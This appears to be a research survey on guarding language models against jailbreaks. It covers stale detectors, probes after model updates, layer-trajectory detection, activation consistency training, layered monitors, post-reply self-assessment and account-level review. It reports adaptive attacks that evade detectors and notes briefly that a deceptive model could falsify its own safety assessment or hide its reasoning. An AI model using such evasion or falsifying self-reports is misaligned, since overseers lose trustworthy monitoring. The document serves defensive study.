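Adding examples of a known attack to a detector can weaken its detection of other attacks. One of the detectors that Tehabsim's team tested compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples. The researchers replaced 200 of these with examples resembling a family of attacks that the detector had missed. On one model, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On another model, detection fell for both the added family and the others, whose average dropped from 47% to 10%. A developer who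 patches a monitor after each new jailbreak therefore needs to retest it on all the old ones.

### Monitors that go out of date

Jailbreaks change over time, as malware does. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A text detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

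Weekly retraining largely solved the problem, even without new human labels. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself and then trained on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. The method works only if jailbreaks change gradually, because a detector that labels an entirely new kind harmless will train on that error. The study also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the detector, and it didn't test probes.

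Probes can also go out of date when the model they read changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested probes on two open models after 12 kinds of update. Storing the model's weights at lower precision rarely did much harm. But after fine-tuning with small add-on sets of weights, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC. Across all the updates, the typical harmfulness probe lost 10 percentage points of recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

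The signal had usually moved instead of disappearing. Aligning the new activations with the old ones took little effort and no labels, and it repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Tsatsos found that probes carried over to successor models with almost no loss, so the damage seems to depend on the kind of update. Without testing, a developer can't safely assume that a probe will survive an update or that it will fail.

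### Where the comparison with malware breaks down

A malware author can buy an antivirus program and test files against it in private, but someone trying to jailbreak a hosted model has to make every attempt through the provider's system. The provider can record failed attempts, suspend accounts and change the monitor without announcing it. Unlike an antivirus company, which doesn't control the programs it inspects, the provider can also change the model and the monitor together, for example by training them so that harmful requests leave a clearer signal.

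This advantage disappears for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can run such a model privately and remove the monitor instead of evading it.

Malware defenders have a different advantage because they can run a suspicious program on an isolated computer and see what it does. Text can't be tested this way, because the harm depends on what a person later does with it. As in Schwarz's example, where a security tester and an intruder send the same prompt, a service needs information from outside the conversation to judge the harm.

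Piet's team partly filled the gap with "active monitoring", which separates a suspected jailbreak from the question it accompanies, combines it with questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but active monitoring found some new kinds that the detector had missed. The test shows whether a jailbreak works on the model, but not what harm an answer would do, and it doesn't apply to a harmful request written without reusable jailbreak text.

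The gap is smaller when a model acts for itself, for example by running commands or sending messages. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that sees every action and can stop each one could exactly enforce a clear list of forbidden actions. Malware researchers did something similar when they began watching programs run instead of only inspecting their code. Monitoring actions in this way doesn't resolve the harder cases, in which a permitted action serves a harmful purpose.

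### What the people who draw the comparison conclude

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) expect attackers to keep winning for now. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, they argue that defenders can't stay ahead as long as new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences. They compare the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that defenders don't yet know about. They also compare safety training to the long effort to secure programs written in languages that allow memory errors. Decades of patches failed to stop attacks that exploit those errors, and the lasting remedies were safer languages or mathematical proof that a program is correct. A language model has a similar weakness because it receives instructions and data in the same stream of text.

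Jailbreaks mainly target safety training, and layered guardrails have since made them somewhat harder to find. Anthropic's paid testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in its production system, far fewer than the jailbreaks bloggers used to collect. But the automated attack on Anthropic's exchange classifier shows that automating the search can make jailbreaks easier to find again.

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini cites image recognition as a warning. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years on images altered to fool a classifier, and made little progress. Carlini thinks text may be easier to defend, because an attacker can change a prompt in far fewer ways than an image. But defences for language models are harder to test. Carlini could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, and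 knew of nobody who could do that for a language model.

Schwinn and colleagues add that automatic attacks on language models are still weaker than those on image classifiers, so a defence that survives them may look stronger than it is. They want researchers to study narrower problems with measurable outcomes, use open models, and test each kind of harm separately. For a feature-level guardrail, that would mean having someone who knows how the monitor works try to evade it, then reporting its recall for one kind of harm at a stated false positive rate and the quality of the answers that got through.

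## Which defences make up for what one internal monitor misses?

A feature-level guardrail misses a harmful request when the harm signal is too weak at the point it monitors, when the signal appears elsewhere, or when the model never represents the request as harmful. No single defence covers all of these cases, so developers combine several. Another defence is worth adding only if it catches harmful requests that the others miss.

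### Checking that layers agree

A jailbreak that makes a prompt look normal at one layer may still leave traces at others. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, propose a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) that looks for such traces. They built it for Llama-3-8B, and it works like this:

1. The developer computes a refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.
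2. For each new prompt, RTV takes the activations of the last five tokens at those layers and computes the cosine similarity of each with that layer's refusal direction. These 15 numbers are the prompt's fingerprint.
3. RTV measures how far the fingerprint is from those of typical harmless prompts, and how far it is from those of plainly harmful prompts.
4. If the smaller of these distances exceeds a threshold, RTV flags the prompt.

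Ordinary distance would work badly here because the 15 numbers tend to rise and fall together. RTV instead uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the numbers normally vary:

d(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here, f is the new fingerprint and μ is the group's average fingerprint. Σ is a table of how much each number varies within the group and how closely each pair of numbers moves together.

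Suppose, in an invented example, that a fingerprint has only two numbers, one for each of two layers. Across harmless prompts, each number averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. A prompt with the fingerprint (0.3, 0.3) is slightly high at both layers, which is common, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1.0. A prompt with the fingerprint (0.3, 0.1) is high at one layer and low at the other, which is rare, so its distance is 4.5. A detector that checked each layer separately would rate both prompts equally normal, but a threshold of 3 on the Mahalanobis distance flags only the second.

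Derya and Sunar first showed that an adaptive attack could get past JBShield, an earlier detector, about half the time. On 164 prompts from that attack, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all of them at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at a rate of 1%. The 81% figure is rough because the test had only 200 other prompts, so a 1% rate amounts to two false alarms.

Like a probe, RTV takes very little compute to run. It also needs no examples of jailbreaks, which should help with new ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught every prompt from five of nine known families of jailbreak and most of the prompts from two others, but only 72% and 58% of those from the last two. The prompts in the hardest family read like natural requests, and their fingerprints resemble those of harmless prompts.

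RTV also leaves plainly harmful requests to the model's own refusal training. Their fingerprints match one of the two reference groups, so RTV lets them through. RTV detects unusual internal states rather than harm, much as the profiles of normal behaviour built by Forrest and colleagues detected unusual activity in computer programs.

Derya and Sunar ran an adaptive attack on RTV using full knowledge of the detector. It succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and used about 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. They attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between overcoming refusal and evading the detector. Overcoming refusal, they found, moves the fingerprint away from the harmless group, while evading the detector requires staying close to that group.

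That conflict may not exist for every jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues found one that lowered the refusal signal to about the level of harmless instructions. Bailey's team also evaded detectors that applied the Mahalanobis distance to raw activations. Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would withstand a similar attack. They tested their defence on a single model, so the 7% is best treated as a lower bound on what a determined tester could achieve.

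### Training the model to see through disguises

Developers can also change the model so that a disguise has less effect on its activations. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested a method that Irpan and colleagues had introduced for this purpose. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) uses pairs of prompts, each with a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. Both prompts end in the same few formatting tokens, usually about six, just before the reply. Training adjusts the model until its activations on those tokens are similar for both versions:

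loss = sum of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖² over all layers and shared tokens

Here h is an activation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the matching activation in the fixed original model. If the plain request gives (3, 1) and the disguised one gives (1, 2), the loss is (1 − 3)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. If training moves the disguised request to (2.8, 1.1), the loss falls to 0.05. The original model refuses the plain request, so the trained model should refuse the disguised one too. Another term in the loss keeps the activations for harmless prompts close to their original values.

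Shah and colleagues used only about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts for each of five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They compared ACT with a method that trains the model to give the same written output for both versions of a prompt. That method has to process the full reasoning for every example, often hundreds or thousands of tokens, while ACT processes only the prompts.

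After ACT, fixed jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the five models. Adaptive attacks worked almost every time on the original models but hardly ever on three of the trained ones. Training on outputs was much less reliable against these attacks.

ACT did less well against prompt injection. In one public test on GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time after ACT and 4.4% after training on outputs. But attacks adapted to each defence succeeded 37.0% of the time after ACT and 57.4% after training on outputs. A developer who ran only the fixed test would therefore have chosen the defence that was weaker against adaptive attacks. Neither method defended a small Gemma model well.

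The defences made the models only modestly less useful. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the models defended against jailbreaks scored within a few points of the originals, although ACT's scores were a few points lower than the other method's. ACT also generally reduced usefulness more in the prompt-injection tests, in return for robustness. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has become more likely to refuse legitimate questions about dangerous subjects, where extra caution would probably do the most damage.

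ACT seems to work mainly by shifting activations along one direction just before the reply. When Shah and colleagues added that direction to a model without ACT training, the model refused jailbreaks. At low strengths, the addition had little effect on harmless prompts. The ACT-trained models also tended to refuse even when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that favoured complying.

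This training might also help a feature-level guardrail. If a disguised request leaves the model in nearly the same state as a plain one, a probe that reads the tokens just before the reply should give both similar scores. But the main experiments measured how often attacks succeeded, not how probes scored them. Fine-tuning can also make existing probes less accurate, so a developer would have to retest the monitor afterwards.

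### Why detectors need different errors

RTV and ACT both rely on the activations of the model being attacked. A second detector can provide independent evidence, but how much it helps depends on both how many requests it misses and which ones.

For example, suppose detector A misses 20 of 100 harmful requests, and the developer can add either B, which misses 20, or C, which misses 35. A request then gets through only if A and the added detector both miss it.

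| Detectors | Missed by both | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16 | 4 |
| A and C | 7 | 7 |

A stronger detector can add less to an existing monitor than a weaker detector would, if it mostly misses the same requests as that monitor. This is why Anthropic gained more by adding a probe to its text classifier than by adding another text classifier.

The second detector also adds false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of harmless requests and those errors are unrelated, the pair flags about 2%. The developer then has to raise the thresholds to return to 1%, which lets through some of the additional attacks the pair would have caught. Ideally, the two detectors would miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

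Two detectors may miss the same attacks even if their errors are unrelated on ordinary test data. A disguise that makes a request look innocent to one may do the same to the other, especially if both learned from similar examples. Developers therefore need to measure how often both miss the same successful jailbreaks.

### Asking the model after it has answered

In October 2026, Anthropic described a check called self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation after replying. The system adds a short instruction after the reply asking for a safety assessment (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. David and Fomin used a similar instruction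 with their probes, but they added it before the reply and read the activations instead of a written verdict.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harmful conversations that both missed don't count as failures, and recall on all harmful conversations could be lower.

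The check takes little computation because the system reuses the stored results of processing the conversation, so Claude only has to process the instruction and generate a few more tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2%.

Self-assessment also improves with model size. 凤凰网 reports that across four model sizes, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, recall on the missing subject hardly fell. A probe trained on a fixed set of labels would probably struggle more with a new kind of harm.

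Self-assessment is less independent than a separate classifier. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a separate classifier is at least isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to help. In self-assessment, the same model judges its own reply with that prompt still in context, so the check can work only if the jailbreak that influenced the reply doesn't also influence the judgment.

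The evidence so far suggests that this often holds. Since June, according to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, so at least some of its errors differ from theirs. But Claude learned to write the assessments from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have inherited that model's blind spots. A model that deliberately deceived its users could also give a false assessment.

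A model's written reasoning could provide further evidence. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this evidence is becoming less reliable because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

### Noticing repeated attempts

Self-assessment did much worse when used to block replies immediately. In that test, 凤凰网 reports, it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. People can see when an attempt has been blocked and learn from the failure. Anthropic therefore runs the check in the background, where users can't see its results. Every night, the system groups the flags by customer, and accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to the safety team.

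Counting flags across an account's requests can make a weak monitor much more effective. Suppose a monitor catches 30% of harmful attempts and flags 1% of harmless requests, and the company reviews any account with at least three flags among 20 requests. If the flags are independent, the company reviews about 96% of accounts that make 20 harmful attempts, but only 0.1% of accounts that make 20 harmless requests.

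Flags in real use aren't independent. A toxicologist who triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more, so experts would make up many of the harmless accounts under review. Similarly, if the monitor can't detect a particular disguise, someone who uses it 20 times may never trigger a flag. Account-level checks therefore work better against people still searching for a jailbreak than against someone who starts with one that works.

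Anthropic has found serious misuse by grouping flags. In one review, it found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and it sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it used the same method to uncover a group that was automating romance and investment scams.

Background review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer. That may be acceptable for fraud or a long cyberattack, where the user needs help many times, but not for a dangerous answer that someone needs only once. Live blocking and background review therefore complement each other.

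Account-level action also depends on knowing which accounts are run by the same operator. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 each. This wasn't a jailbreak campaign, but it shows that an operation can spread across so many accounts that suspending one removes only a tiny part of it.

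Privacy is another difficulty, because a company can't look for patterns across conversations it doesn't keep. Some business customers require that Anthropic retain no data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a public test of a tool for these customers in November 2026. The tool flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

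Information about the user can also prevent false alarms. 凤凰网 reports that administrators can add a note describing authorised security research to the self-assessment instruction, and Claude then stops flagging work on the approved targets. In a post about Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says that until it can better limit access to people it trusts, it expects to block some high-risk work that security professionals do routinely. Schwarz similarly suggests that services verify a user's role.

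### Repairing gaps quickly

Since no known defence stops every new attack, the time a company takes to respond matters too. Suppose people use a new jailbreak successfully 50 times a day. If the company needs ten days to notice it and four to fix it, the jailbreak works 700 times. If another company with an equally good detector notices it in two days and fixes it in one, the jailbreak works 150 times.

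Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, recommend running AI protection the way security companies run malware protection. A company would watch for new threats, use several layers of defence and respond fast, rather than promise immunity. Their system has a threat intelligence service that turns reports of new attacks into detection rules or training data, a data platform that collects information and monitors performance, and a release platform that updates the detectors without interrupting customers. They note that earlier research mostly tested individual detectors, not complete systems that keep adapting.

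Piet's weekly retraining shows how much fast updates can achieve, but Tehabsim's results show that an update can also make a detector worse at catching other attacks. A good release process would therefore test every update on older attacks and harmless requests before releasing it to customers.

New cases can come from security researchers, whom Anthropic invites to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a public programme. They can also come from misuse operations that a company detects and stops. Anthropic says it used what it learned from operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, and that it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Developers could also share detection rules if they used a system such as GAVEL.

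A company can also repair parts of the system other than the monitor. When Anthropic finds a recurring problem in Claude's outputs, it can change the training or adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. It can also make its classifiers more cautious. For Fable 5, the company widened what it calls the safety margin, so the classifiers catch more harmful requests but also block more that are probably harmless. Like any lower threshold, this helps only against requests that score close to the old threshold.

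### What an evaluation should report

Claims about any of these defences are only as good as the tests behind them. When a company calls a model safer than the one before, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out, it means that the model did better on a set of tests that somebody built. For a guardrail, five results are especially informative:

- Success rates in adaptive tests. The evaluation should state the testers' access to the defence and how much effort they spent. ACT's results on prompt injection show that fixed attacks can rank two defences in the wrong order.
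- Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate. The evaluation should also give the number of harmless prompts. If a monitor flags none of 100 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm.
- Recall for each family of attacks, including families left out of training. RTV's average over nine known families was 90%, which hides the 58% for the hardest one.
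- False alarms on harmless requests that closely match harmful ones. Schwarz's matched pairs exposed errors that a standard test had missed.
- The quality of the answers that get through. An evaluation that counts only whether the model replied treats a useless answer and an expert one as equally dangerous.

How useful an answer is to an attacker also depends on what they could do without the model. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks takes this into account. It scores how far the answers take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack and how easily others could find it. If the answers add nothing to existing tools, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores.

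The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then would have been rated severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Developers therefore need to update the baseline for answer quality as other tools improve, even if the model and its guardrail stay the same.
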